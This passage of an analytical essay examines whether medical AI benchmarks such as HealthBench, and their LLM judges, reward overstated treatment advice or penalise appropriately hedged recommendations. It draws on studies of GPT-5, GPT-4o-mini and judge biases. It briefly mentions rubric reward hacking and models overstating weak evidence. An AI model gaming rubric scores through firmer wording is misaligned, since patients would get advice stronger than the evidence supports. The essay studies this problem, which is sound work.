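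Experts outside cardiology have taken a similar but less firm position. *Reporting standards for guideline-based performance measures* (Nothacker, Stokes and colleagues, 2016) sets out standards for the Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline organisations. It treats weak recommendations, including those worded "can be considered", as unsuitable for measures that hold doctors to account, because such recommendations describe options for individual situations. It also notes an international debate about which recommendations are adequate sources for such measures. Only 12 experts completed the final round of voting.

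Their standards contain a more modest requirement that would be easy to copy: anyone who builds a measure from a guideline should state the quality of the evidence or the strength of the recommendation behind it. HealthBench has no such requirement. *GAPS* notes that it provides no formal link between its rubrics and the medical evidence hierarchy. The vasopressin criterion includes its class of recommendation only because the physician who wrote it chose to.

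### How far the comparison holds

Cardiology largely bars conditional recommendations from being used as performance measures, but a similar ban on rubric criteria would be too strict. A hospital doesn't lose money when an answer omits drug D, and a score of 1.00 doesn't lead to a patient receiving it, because the rubric grades advice rather than treatment. Each rubric also belongs to one conversation, so its author can fit the criteria to the patient, while a performance measure has to cover thousands of people. A ban would stop benchmarks from testing a large part of medicine.

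The comparison does hold for public reporting, which cardiology's rule covers as well as payment. Developers publish benchmark scores to compare their products with others. Ravichandran and colleagues, for example, compare their assistant's 0.68 on HealthBench's hard subset with 0.46 for GPT-5. Readers can't tell whether any of the points behind such a ranking reward firmness that the guidelines don't support. But the scoring has no equivalent of cardiology's exclusion for patients who decline. Answer B tells the patient that she may reasonably say no, and it can lose 7 points for doing so under "recommends drug D".

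The most important similarity is that a criterion can become a training target. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses rubric criteria as rewards to train models to give better health answers. One of its general criteria requires the response to be "according to the latest clinical guidelines related to the condition". Both "start drug D" and "drug D is an option" could pass, since both agree with the guideline about the drug. Doctors who know their patients can decide that a performance measure doesn't fit, but a reward changes the model itself, and the resulting habit can carry over to patients whom no rubric author had in mind. In that respect, a badly worded criterion could do more damage than a badly chosen performance measure, although only if many criteria share the fault.

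Rubrics can turn into specifications even without training. To predict which models would do well after further training, Li and colleagues needed pairs of good and subtly flawed answers. They prompted a language model to write a good answer that met the whole rubric. Their prompt labels all positive criteria "MANDATORY INCLUSIONS" and requires any specific fact in them to be "present and unambiguous". For the cardiac arrest conversation, this makes the Class 2b vasopressin option compulsory in the ideal answer. The physician who wrote the criterion was marking an answer, and may not have meant that every good answer had to include that option.

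### Guidance that never reaches a question

A benchmark can also lose the strength of recommendations earlier, when its designers choose which guidance to test. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built TempoMed-Bench, which has 721 multiple-choice questions about how guidelines have changed. One language model extracted the differences between an older and a newer guideline from the same organisation. A second model scored each difference 1, 0.5 or 0, according to whether the new recommendation replaced or modified the old one.

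The second model's prompt lists several changes that do not count as substantive, including "increased certainty without strategy change" and "stronger wording without new clinical action". These exclusions would cover a panel's move from "consider drug D" to "offer drug D" for the same patients, because the drug stays the same. The prompt also lists "may be considered", when it appears without context, as vague language that weakens a comparison, alongside "controversial" and "case-by-case". Guideline panels often use "may be considered" deliberately to show how strong a recommendation is.

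Under a clarification at the end of the prompt, a change that affects only relative preference, recommendation strength or wording should score 0.5 instead of 1. This doesn't fit well with the main scoring guide, which gives 0 to a difference with "no meaningful change in guidance", so the model could reasonably give such a change 0 or 0.5, but not 1.

Guan and colleagues had a practical reason to be strict. Each of their questions offers the new recommendation as the correct answer and the old one as a wrong answer, so the two have to be clearly different. "Consider drug D" and "offer drug D" would make a confusing pair of options, especially in a benchmark that mainly tests whether a model's knowledge is up to date. As a result, some changes that matter a great deal in practice count as minor. If the next American heart failure guideline raised SGLT2 inhibitors from Class 2a to Class 1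 for patients with preserved ejection fraction, the change would probably count under the prompt as stronger wording without a new action. Yet it could turn a quality measure for cardiologists into a performance measure tied to public reporting and payments. It would also turn a treatment that some patients might reasonably refuse into one that nearly all of them should want.

TempoMed-Bench uses no rubrics, so its prompt isn't evidence of how HealthBench's physicians worked. The vasopressin criterion shows that they turned conditional guidance into a required point at least once, but nobody has published a count of the HealthBench criteria that come from conditional recommendations, so we don't know how often they did this.

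Counting them all would be laborious because, without links from criteria to guidelines, researchers would have to find the recommendation behind each criterion and look up its grade. Some criteria probably rest on a physician's experience rather than a guideline. Newer benchmarks make this easier. Zhao and colleagues link every criterion that states a medical claim to a specific passage in a dated version of its source, so a reader can check whether the passage uses "should" or "consider". For HealthBench, a random sample of a few hundred criteria about treatment would be enough for a rough estimate.

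## Whether the scoring rewards overstatement

As the drug D example showed, a rubric that checks only content gives an overstated answer full marks. But overstatement has a scoring advantage over correct wording only when a properly hedged answer risks being marked "not met" and the overstated one does not.

### The gain from firm wording

Suppose two answers differ only in how firmly they advise drug D. One presence criterion, worth *w* points, concerns the drug. The judge marks it as met with probability *p* for the firm answer and *q* for the hedged one. Both answers earn the same *R* points from the other criteria, and the rubric's positive points add up to *W*. On average the firm answer scores (*R* + *wp*)/*W* and the hedged one (*R* + *wq*)/*W*, so firmness gains:

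$$\frac{w(p-q)}{W}$$

The earlier rubric has 7 of its 20 points on drug D. If *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.60, the gain is 7 × 0.35 / 20, or about 0.12. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured them for HealthBench.

The 0.12 gain is an average over many gradings. In a single grading, the criterion adds either 0.35 or nothing to an answer's score. If the two verdicts are independent, the answers tie 59% of the time, the firm one scores higher 38% of the time, and the hedged one scores higher 3% of the time. The gain disappears when *p* equals *q* and becomes a loss when *q* is higher, as it should be under a criterion such as "presents drug D as optional".

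A penalty criterion can also cancel the advantage of firm answers. Suppose the rubric deducts points from an answer that "presents drug D as the only reasonable choice", and the judge applies the penalty to 80% of firm answers and 5% of hedged ones. A deduction of about 3.3 points would then cancel the advantage. HealthBench has some penalties of this kind, such as one in the sertraline rubric for saying that schedule changes "always require" a visit. But most of its criteria reflect content that an answer should include. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 76.1% of HealthBench's rubrics as presence checks and 22.5% as absence checks.

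Even if overstatement earns a real advantage, it could be hard to see in a model's total score. If one conversation in 20 had a criterion like the one above, consistently firm wording would raise the overall score by about 0.006. In the mental health comparison by Flathers and colleagues, the gap between the strictest and the most lenient judge was about 0.11. Overstating its advice would hardly improve a model's leaderboard position, but training could still reinforce the habit because it rewards each answer separately.

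Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that language models used as graders prefer firm wording. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had several models score job interview answers. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and every model scored the hedged answers lower. Those graders gave marks on a scale rather than yes-or-no verdicts, and an employer may want confidence for its own sake. The result still makes it plausible that *p* exceeds *q* for some medical criteria, but the size of the gap doesn't carry over to them.

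### What GPT-5 got right and how firmly it said it

Maida and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They took all 59 statements from four European guidelines on the colon and rectum, along with the strength and quality of evidence the panels had assigned. The guidelines cover polyp removal, follow-up after polyp removal, follow-up after bowel cancer treatment, and inherited cancer risk. For each statement, they wrote a short clinical case and asked GPT-5 (version 5.2) for the most appropriate management under current guidelines.

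Three experts in colorectal endoscopy marked each answer yes or no for adherence to the guideline and, separately, for calibration of wording, and the majority decided each mark. An answer passed on calibration only if its wording and tone suited both the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. For example, an answer that used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation could pass on adherence but fail on calibration.

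| Statements | Number | Adherence | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| Strong recommendations | 44 | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Weak recommendations | 15 | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence | 41 | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| Low-quality evidence | 18 | 88.9% | 44.4% |

A rubric that checked only adherence would capture only the third column, where GPT-5 did slightly better on weak recommendations than on strong ones. Overall, 54 answers passed on adherence and 44 on calibration, so at least 10 gave the right advice but failed on calibration, and would have earned full marks under that rubric.

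Maida and colleagues then asked every question again, this time telling GPT-5 to consider the strength of the recommendation and the evidence and word its answer accordingly. The number of calibrated answers rose from 44 to 56 (94.9%). The number of adherent answers rose only from 54 to 57, which could easily be chance. A developer who compared the two prompts with an adherence-only rubric would have seen little reason to prefer the second prompt, even though it corrected most of the badly worded answers.

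The second prompt is also some evidence against the stronger claim that firm wording scores higher. GPT-5 improved mostly by becoming less assertive, and it didn't lose marks for adherence. For these experts, *q* was apparently about as high as *p*. They knew what each panel had written and could recognise "may be considered" as agreement with it. A judge that sees only the criterion "recommends drug D" may well be stricter.

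The calibration rate of 33.3% is based on only 15 weak recommendations, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 15% to 58%. GPT-5 answered each question only once, and a second run might have produced different results. The prompt also asked for the single most appropriate approach, which encourages a firm reply.

The reviewers knew the strength of each recommendation while they marked the wording. They needed to know the strength to compare it with the wording, but this may have led them to look harder for firm language when a recommendation was weak. In a stricter design, they would have rated the firmness of each answer before learning the panel's grade. The reviewers agreed with one another very closely, but they could still have shared a bias.

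Some of the counts are also inconsistent. Maida and colleagues report 44 calibrated answers, but their split by strength adds up to 43 (38 strong and 5 weak) and their split by evidence adds up to 45 (37 and 8). An error of one answer in either direction wouldn't change the main finding, since even 6 out of 15 would be a poor result.

The other figures in the same table allow a partial reconstruction of the results by recommendation strength and evidence quality. GPT-5 suitably worded 31 of the 34 strong recommendations with high- or moderate-quality evidence and 13 of the remaining 25 statements. These counts do add up to 44. If they are right and each of the other two splits is off by one, GPT-5 suitably worded five or six of the seven weak recommendations based on better evidence, but at most one of the eight based on low-quality evidence.

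On that reading, GPT-5 mostly overstated recommendations that were both weak and poorly supported. It did fairly well on cases like the lung cancer example, where the trials are sound but the recommendation is weak. This is only a hypothesis, because the groups are tiny and the reconstruction starts from a table with mistakes in it. It is worth testing because, if it is true, a criterion about the quality of evidence might catch much of the overstatement without mentioning the strength of the recommendation.

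Maida and colleagues used none of HealthBench's conversations, rubrics or points, and human experts marked the answers. Their cases came straight from guideline statements, while most HealthBench conversations involve patients. The experts marked GPT-5's answers as written, rather than comparing a firm and a hedged version of the same answer. The study therefore shows how often answers contain something a content-only rubric would miss, but it can't be used to estimate *p* and *q* under a HealthBench judge.

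### Evidence grades in the model and in its answers

A scoring rule has limited effect if the model can't tell strong evidence from weak. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) examined this ability in 22 open-weight models, which researchers can download and inspect for internal activity, with up to 70 billion parameters. The models read short clinical claims, each graded high, moderate, low or very low for the strength of its evidence.

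As a model processes a claim, it produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Tayebi Arasteh trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from those numbers and separately asked each model to state the grade. The classifier picked the correct grade out of four about 47% of the time in a typical model. The models' stated grades were correct about 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Eight worked examples in the prompt didn't help, and six of the models gave no usable grades without examples.

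The hidden-state classifier seems to have learned the vocabulary that tends to accompany strong or weak claims, rather than a general measure of how well a claim is supported. In Tayebi Arasteh's own checks, a classifier that used only the words of the claim did better than the one that used hidden states, and combining the two brought no improvement. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the hidden-state classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its performance fell to about chance. The classifier's results therefore don't establish that the models represent the strength of the evidence internally but fail to express it in their answers.

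The answer key also calls for some caution, because 19,870 of the 20,611 graded claims came from reports of single trials. Tayebi Arasteh graded these by sorting their automatic risk-of-bias scores into bands relative to one another, with the top band counting as "moderate". A model that reads one sentence about a trial can hardly infer where the trial ranks in that collection. Only 346 claims came from the two American recommendation panels in the data. The result is therefore better evidence about grading individual trial findings than about judging a panel's recommendation.

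GPT-5's improvement under the second prompt suggests that a stronger model can match its wording to a well-known guideline when asked. Tayebi Arasteh didn't test closed models such as GPT-5, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that some overstatement comes from gaps in a model's knowledge and some occurs because no one asked for calibrated wording. Better scoring could reduce the second kind but would do less about the first.

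The judge is also a language model. If a criterion says only "expresses appropriate confidence in the treatment", the judge has to work out how much confidence the guideline supports. A physician who has already looked up the guideline panel's grade can avoid this by writing the criterion as "presents the treatment as optional".

### Errors on weak cardiology recommendations

*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (Wang and Chen, 2026) comes closer to showing a scoring key that rewards firmness. Part of its benchmark uses 2,581 recommendations by the American Heart Association. For each one, a model had to say whether evidence supported the recommendation, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, got 94% right. Of its 158 errors, 115 were on class 2b recommendations, the weakest positive class, and almost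 none were on classes 1 and 3.

Wang and Chen conclude that the model's uncertainty reflects ambiguity in the clinical evidence, which would make the model least reliable where the guidelines' recommendations are least certain. The model did make fewer errors where the research was strongest, with only 3 on recommendations backed by the best trial evidence, compared with 81 on those with limited data and 20 on those based on expert opinion.

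The direction of the errors supports another reading, that the answer key is too firm. The key's answer was "yes" in all 158 cases. The model answered "unknown" in 132 of them and "no" in 26, and it never answered "yes" where the key had a different answer. The key therefore reduced recommendations that a treatment "may be reasonable" to a plain "yes", and the model lost marks for expressing doubt.

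One of the "no" errors concerned tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, for spontaneous bleeding inside the brain. The guideline panel wrote that the drug's effectiveness was "not well established". The key's answer was "yes", and Wang and Chen class the model's "no" as contradicting the guideline. "No" is arguably too strong, since an unproven treatment may still work, but "yes" looks at least as far from what the panel wrote. In another case, the model answered "unknown" when asked whether a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries improves survival in patients with stable disease in three vessels. Wang and Chen describe the guideline's support as conditional but still count the answer as a "hedging/uncertainty" error.

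A model that answered "yes" to every question would have avoided all 158 errors, so the scoring rewards overstatement on these items at least. The comparison with HealthBench is imperfect because the models chose from three fixed answers and couldn't explain their choice. "Unknown" isn't ideal for a class 2b recommendation, since the panel did lean towards the treatment. But none of the three answers means "a weak yes", so the model had to pick one that was either wrong or too firm.

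The two readings are compatible. GPT-4o-mini may really be less certain about weaker recommendations, and the answer key may not allow credit for that uncertainty. The preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) reports that the model also rated the strength of each recommendation from 1 to 5. Classes 1 and 3 averaged above 4.0, class 2a just under 4.0 and class 2b about 3.6. The differences are small but in the right order. If the model saw each recommendation in its original wording, as the published example suggests, it may simply have inferred the strength from phrases such as "is reasonable".

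GPT-4o-mini sometimes overstated the evidence too. Wang and Chen tested it on questions from Cochrane reviews, which systematically collect and assess the research on a treatment. The possible answers included "no evidence". The model made 3,383 errors, and in about half of them it answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no" or "no evidence". GPT-5 made similar mistakes. When asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy use their arms, it acknowledged that no randomised trials existed but still answered "yes".

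The Cochrane questions could expose overstatement because they included cases in which "yes" was wrong. The cardiology errors were all on the side of being too cautious. Whether a model looks too bold or too cautious depends partly on which answers the benchmark's key allows. Similarly, a rubric that contains "recommends drug D" but no criterion that a firm answer could fail cannot expose overstatement.

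Wang and Chen's method of building their keys may have made this worse. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, and human reviewers then checked samples of those based on Cochrane reviews and on narrative guidelines. They found most of them sound but noticed a tendency toward confident conclusions that sometimes understated uncertainty or overlooked low-quality evidence. They didn't check the cardiology items. Anyone who has a language model write rubrics should look for the same tendency, because a key that overstates the guideline will mark careful answers as wrong.

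### The missing test on HealthBench

No published test appears to have rescored HealthBench answers after changing only how firmly they recommend a treatment, though several similar tests have changed something else.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took answers that OpenAI's o3 model had written for 500 HealthBench conversations. They had another model insert a single clinical error without changing the rest of the answer, then graded both versions with the original rubric. They compared 1,921 pairs, covering 13 types of error. The most common result was a tie. The original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower, and it scored higher in a majority of pairs for just 3 of the 13 types. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored about the same as the safe version.

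One of the 13 error types was overconfidence, which Farrow and colleagues define as unwarranted confidence about a diagnosis or an outcome, as in "the condition is definitely cancer". Overstated advice is a related but different problem, because advice can be too firm even when the diagnosis is certain. The overall results combine all the error types, so they don't measure overstatement separately.

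Their explanation for the ties does apply, though. Criteria written for one question separated good answers from damaged ones better than generic criteria did, but only if they covered the fact the error altered. By the same logic, changing "consider" to "start" should usually leave the score alone unless a criterion specifies that the treatment is optional. This supports the claim that rubrics fail to penalize overstatement, but it doesn't show that they reward it.

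Clinicians also disagree about how much overconfidence matters. Farrow and colleagues had pairs of reviewers judge whether the inserted errors could change a patient's diagnosis or management. The reviewers always agreed about wrong doses, but for overconfidence they agreed on only three of nine pairs. A rubric author who leaves out a criterion on firmness may therefore be judging, as some of these reviewers evidently did, that overconfidence wouldn't change the patient's care.

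The way physicians group criteria can change scores considerably even when the answers stay the same. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, studied HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark of 525 tasks for clinicians. They split criteria with several parts into separate ones and regraded the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations moved by up to 15.9 percentage points, but the ranking of the six models did not change.

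*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which should have reversed the judge's verdicts. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of the pairs of original and reversed criteria when one model wrote the answers, and in 32.2% when another did. A judge that often gives the same verdict after a complete reversal is unlikely to score "recommends" and "suggests" differently.

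An inattentive judge brings *p* and *q* closer together in the formula, so firm wording gains less. The same inattention would weaken any criterion written to catch overstatement. Farrow and colleagues cite a study by Sharma in which HealthBench scores changed a lot when sentences in the answer were negated and much less when irrelevant material was added. A change from "consider drug D" to "start drug D" falls somewhere between those two, but finding out where would require testing it.

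The experiment would be simple to run because *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI-written peer review, supplies most of the method. Its prompt has a model rewrite a text with less confidence while keeping every fact, number and citation and about the same length. For HealthBench, researchers could select criteria that rest on conditional recommendations, prepare a firm and a hedged version of each answer, and have the usual judge grade both. Clinicians would need to confirm that only the firmness had changed. Keeping the content fixed takes some care, because a well-hedged answer often explains what the choice depends on, and that explanation could earn points under other criteria.

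Even a small study of this kind could detect a large effect. If *p* were 0.95 and *q* 0.60, about 20 verdicts on each version would probably reveal the difference. If *q* were 0.90, it would take more than 400, and the gain on the 7-point criterion would be less than 0.02. Researchers should report the results separately for "recommends", "mentions" and "presents as optional", because an average over all three could hide a gain under one wording and a loss under another.

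## Whether the scoring penalises appropriate hedging

Hedging can raise or lower a score, depending on the criteria. Some HealthBench criteria reward a model for expressing uncertainty. Others require a recommendation, and a conditional one meets them only if the judge accepts it as a recommendation. A benchmark can therefore reward a vague hedge in one conversation and penalise a careful conditional answer in another.

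### What HealthBench's hedging criteria credit

HealthBench has a theme on responding under uncertainty, and it labels each conversation in that theme by the kind of uncertainty involved. Uncertainty is reducible if the user has left out information that would help settle the question. It is irreducible if nothing the user could add would help, because the answer is beyond current medical knowledge. A third label marks conversations with no uncertainty. Depending on the label, a good reply is a request for the missing facts, an acknowledgement of the limits of medical knowledge or a direct answer.

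These labels concern what is known, but a conditional recommendation often depends on what the patient wants. A conversation about the earlier lung cancer patient could therefore be labelled "no uncertainty" even though the advice should depend on his preferences. His preferences could also count as missing information, which a model can ask about. Either way, a label for a whole conversation can't show how firmly a model should word one recommendation in it.

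Ravichandran and colleagues reprint a conversation about a headache in which the user refused to give details that could have reduced the uncertainty. The assistant replied that it could not diagnose the headache from so little information, listed possible causes from dehydration to infection, and advised seeing a professional. This reply earned 5 points under the criterion "Use appropriate hedging or conditional responses for uncertain areas".

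The assistant earned another 5 points under a criterion that requires the reply to answer the query and recommend professional advice. The published explanation for that verdict covers only the professional advice. A strict judge might have withheld the points on the grounds that declining to diagnose a headache doesn't answer a question about its cause. That would have penalised the assistant for the same caution that earned it the first 5 points, since any "final cause" it named would have been a guess.

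The hedging criterion also doesn't specify which statement needs a hedge, so an answer can earn the points for hedging one statement while overstating another. Suppose the same criterion appeared in the rubric about drug D. An answer could tell the patient to start D and then add that researchers don't know how long treatment should last. A judge could reasonably award the points for the second statement, which hedges appropriately about an uncertain area, even though the advice to start D is too firm.

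Hedging words also reveal less about a model's confidence than they seem to. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and checking how often these contradicted it, and averaged the confidence behind each hedging phrase. The average for a given phrase changed from one dataset to another, and within a dataset the averages for different phrases were close together. Most models ranked the phrases fairly consistently across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation across datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences.

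That study measured models' confidence in their own statements rather than a panel's grade, but it still suggests that a judge can't learn much from whether an answer says "perhaps" or "it is likely". In a medical answer, "may" can mean that the model is unsure of its facts, that the research is weak, or that the choice is up to the patient. In the lung cancer case, the panel meant only the last of these.

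### How judges treat hedged answers

An answer is more likely to lose points when the criterion is "recommends drug D" and the answer recommends D conditionally. An early test suggested the penalty could be large. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, had Llama-3-70B choose between answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons. When the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to its answers without changing their content, its share fell to 22.8%.

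Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is closer to the task of HealthBench's judge, which doesn't choose between answers. Five judges each read a factual question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct. The table shows how many of 844 correct answers by GPT-4 each judge accepted in each of three versions with the same content.

| Judge | Plain wording | Added certainty | Added doubt |
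|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Llama-3-70B accepted nearly as many hedged answers as plain ones when it judged each answer alone, although it was strongly biased against hedged answers when choosing between two. This may be because a judge uses tone to choose between similar answers, which it has no need to do when it sees only one. The fall from 58.6% to 22.8% in the paired test therefore probably overstates how much a benchmark like HealthBench would penalise hedging.

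A medical judge could still penalise hedging, because GPT-4o rejected many more answers when they expressed doubt. If the medical judge behaved the same way, *p* in the earlier formula would be about 0.93 and *q* about 0.74. Hedging would then lower the score on the drug D rubric by 7 × 0.19 / 20, or about 0.07. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, hedging would raise the score very slightly.

No judge accepted more answers when the answers contained phrases expressing certainty, such as "I am confident that". These judges did penalise doubt, so "start drug D" might score better than a hedged version, but "you must start drug D" would score no better than "start drug D".

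Human judges showed no such bias against hedging. Lee and colleagues gave 100 of the answers to nine people, with three judging each version. Their verdicts were 87.3% accurate for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. In the study by Maida and colleagues, the endoscopy experts likewise didn't mark GPT-5 down for adherence when it worded its advice more carefully. If a rubric's judge penalises hedging, it is probably marking answers differently from how physicians would.

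The hedges in these experiments typically express doubt about an answer that is certain, as in "I'm not sure, but the first prime number that comes after 50 is 53". Conditional medical advice needn't express any doubt. An answer that leaves the decision about drug D to the patient can state with complete confidence that the choice is open, so a judge that marks down "I'm not sure" may not mark down that wording.

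All five judges are also old by now, but researchers still treat the problem as unresolved. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes "confidence bias" among the seven biases it tests. It pairs wrong answers that begin with phrases like "It is definitively established that" with correct answers that begin with "It is possible that". This test is demanding, but it changes both answers at once, so a wrong choice wouldn't show whether the judge rewarded certainty or penalised hedging. A penalty for hedging matters more for a rubric.

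*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in judges, suggests that a judge can favour both assertiveness and qualification. It lists positive associations of 0.149 for assertiveness, 0.146 for qualification and 0.085 for acknowledging limitations. But nearly every attribute in the list has a positive association, including verbosity and humour, so these figures don't show that judges value hedging in particular.

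### When a conditional recommendation looks like half a recommendation

A judge might decide that the hedged answer "drug D is an option" only partly meets the criterion "recommends drug D", and fail it for that reason rather than for its tone.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, found a wide gap between models' and experts' marks that may come from such cases. They trained a model to write research plans and asked experts in machine learning to check the plans against rubrics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 marked the same items. The models' marks matched the experts' 89% to 98% of the time when the experts failed a plan on an item, but only 22% to 49% of the time when they passed it.

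The effect on a plan's total score is large. If experts passed a plan on eight of ten items, GPT-5 would pass it on about 2.4 and Gemini on about 3.9, at the rates for the trained model's plans. Goel and colleagues suggest that the models and experts probably interpreted partial fulfilment differently. They note that the experts were generally lenient and passed an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly.

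The grading instructions may explain part of the gap. Besides applying the rubric, the models had to check the relevant part of each plan against seven general guidelines, and the plan failed the item if that part violated any of them. One guideline requires a detailed, specific solution with no vague terms or ambiguity. This makes sense for a research plan, where "we may consider a control group" is a real weakness. But a medical judge with the same guideline might fail "drug D may be considered", even though a panel could have chosen those words deliberately.

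Judges can also be too lenient. Goel and colleagues found that the smaller models they could run themselves often were, and they made the grader list a plan's weaknesses before marking it. A developer can evidently make a judge stricter or more lenient by changing its prompt.

A judge that is equally strict with all answers doesn't penalise hedging in particular. Goel and colleagues didn't compare firm plans with hedged ones, so their results make a penalty for hedging plausible but don't measure it.

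### What judges' instructions say about weak and strong advice

HealthBench's instructions contain no rule about the strength of advice, but some newer medical benchmarks come closer to having one. *NPCBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. It includes 103 consultation questions with 1,726 criteria. The specialists who wrote the criteria separated essential conclusions from supporting evidence and from conditional recommendations, so a response can earn credit separately for stating a condition. The prompt for the model under test also includes an instruction to mention important uncertainty or missing information when relevant.

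Their judge follows two rules about hedging. On a positive criterion, it must fail an answer that is "vague, generic, or only partially satisfies the item". It must pass an answer that states uncertainty appropriately if the criterion allows uncertainty or missing information. The instructions also include an example of a firm answer that should fail. The criterion requires the answer to state that the severity of a side effect cannot be determined from the available information, but the answer assigns grade 2, so the correct verdict is "false". HealthBench's instructions have no such example.

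Whether a hedged answer passes depends on the criterion's wording. "Presents drug D as optional" clearly allows uncertainty, but "Recommends drug D" has no such allowance, so a judge could find that a conditional answer only partially satisfies the criterion and fail it. The physician who writes the criterion has to decide in advance whether a hedge is acceptable.

Good instructions don't guarantee accurate verdicts either. Wang and colleagues compared their main judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with physicians on 1,013 verdicts. The judge agreed 51.8% of the time when physicians said a criterion was met, and 85.8% of the time when they said it wasn't. These figures cover both criteria that award credit and criteria that penalise errors, so the judge was missing errors as well as withholding earned credit. The verdicts came from answers to only six cases.

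GPT-4.1, the usual judge for HealthBench, was more balanced in a smaller check of 262 verdicts. It agreed with 80% of the physicians' positive verdicts and 74% of their negative ones. GPT-OSS-120B also did better on that sample, agreeing with 74% of the positive verdicts and 91% of the negative ones. A judge's strictness can thus vary a lot with the answers it marks, and it would be wrong to assume that HealthBench's judge is as strict as the models that graded research plans.

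General-purpose judges sometimes receive rules about precise wording but none about the strength of advice. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) prints two prompts that require judges to distinguish "exactly" from "at least", but neither has a similar rule for "must", "should" and "may". With one prompt, the judge decides whether the answer satisfies the criterion, and with the other, whether it "fully" satisfies it. The word "fully" could change the verdict on an answer that recommends drug D with a condition.

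*MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does address the strength of guidance, but mainly by penalising guidance that is weaker than an expert reference. Models write a chapter of medical guidance on a type of tumour, and GPT-4.1 scores it from 0 to 10 against the reference, which counts as a perfect 10. GPT-4.1 subtracts points for differences. Its instructions require it to lower the score for any "missing, weaker, or less specific content", and they list "weaker guidance in several areas" among the faults of a text that deserves 6 or 7.

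No rule mentions guidance that is too strong. The judge could still penalise it, because it must also score how far an answer is from the reference, and overstated guidance differs from the reference. If the overstatement looked dangerous, the judge could treat it as a "potentially unsafe" recommendation, which scores 2 or 3. But it could equally treat the change from "consider" to "recommend" as a difference in wording without clinical impact, which allows a score of 8 or 9.

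Marking down weaker guidance can be justified. If the reference firmly recommends a treatment and the model only suggests considering it, the model has misreported the advice. But the instructions name only this error and leave the opposite one, guidance stronger than the reference, to the judge's discretion. When the strength of the reference is unclear, a model would therefore score better by giving the stronger recommendation. This seems at odds with the writing prompt, which instructs the model to reflect the strength and limitations of the evidence.

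The imbalance probably has little effect on the published results, because the references come from the World Health Organization's classification of tumours and deal mostly with description and diagnosis. Only 100 of their 5,133 separate claims concern treatment. The imbalance would matter much more if somebody reused the instructions to grade treatment guidelines. Three medical experts who scored 40 of the texts tended to give higher marks overall than the judge did, and the average gap was 2.21 points.

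### Evasion and useful hedging

Penalising some hedges is reasonable. Patients ask questions because they want help with a decision, and a model can avoid ever being wrong by telling them that everything depends on the individual. Such an answer may leave a patient without a treatment that most informed people would choose. A judge would be right to fail every answer that uses "may" to avoid giving a recommendation, because a benchmark that rewarded any sign of uncertainty would encourage unhelpful answers.

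The most helpful test of a hedge is whether it names the condition that the choice depends on. For example, one answer might tell a patient that drug D may be suitable for some people and that she should discuss it with her doctor. Another might tell her that most people in her position take D, but that declining is reasonable if avoiding its side effects matters more to her than a small reduction in risk. Both answers leave the decision open, but only the second gives her a way to make it and tells her which option the panel favours.

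An answer by DR. INFO, the assistant that Ravichandran and colleagues tested, contains both kinds of hedge. A clinician writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is deteriorating and short of oxygen. The assistant suggests considering a particular four-drug combination "if resistance patterns allow", a condition that the clinician can check with a laboratory result. It also writes that management should be individualised according to drug resistance, severity and "patient-specific factors", which is true of almost any infection and doesn't tell the clinician what to do differently for this patient.

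Neither of the two criteria shown for this conversation credits or penalises the assistant's two hedges. The assistant earned 5 points for a relevant reply and lost the other 5 because it didn't refer the patient to emergency care early and clearly. A good answer can need both conditional and unconditional advice. In this case, the choice of drugs depended on test results, but the patient needed urgent help whatever the results were.

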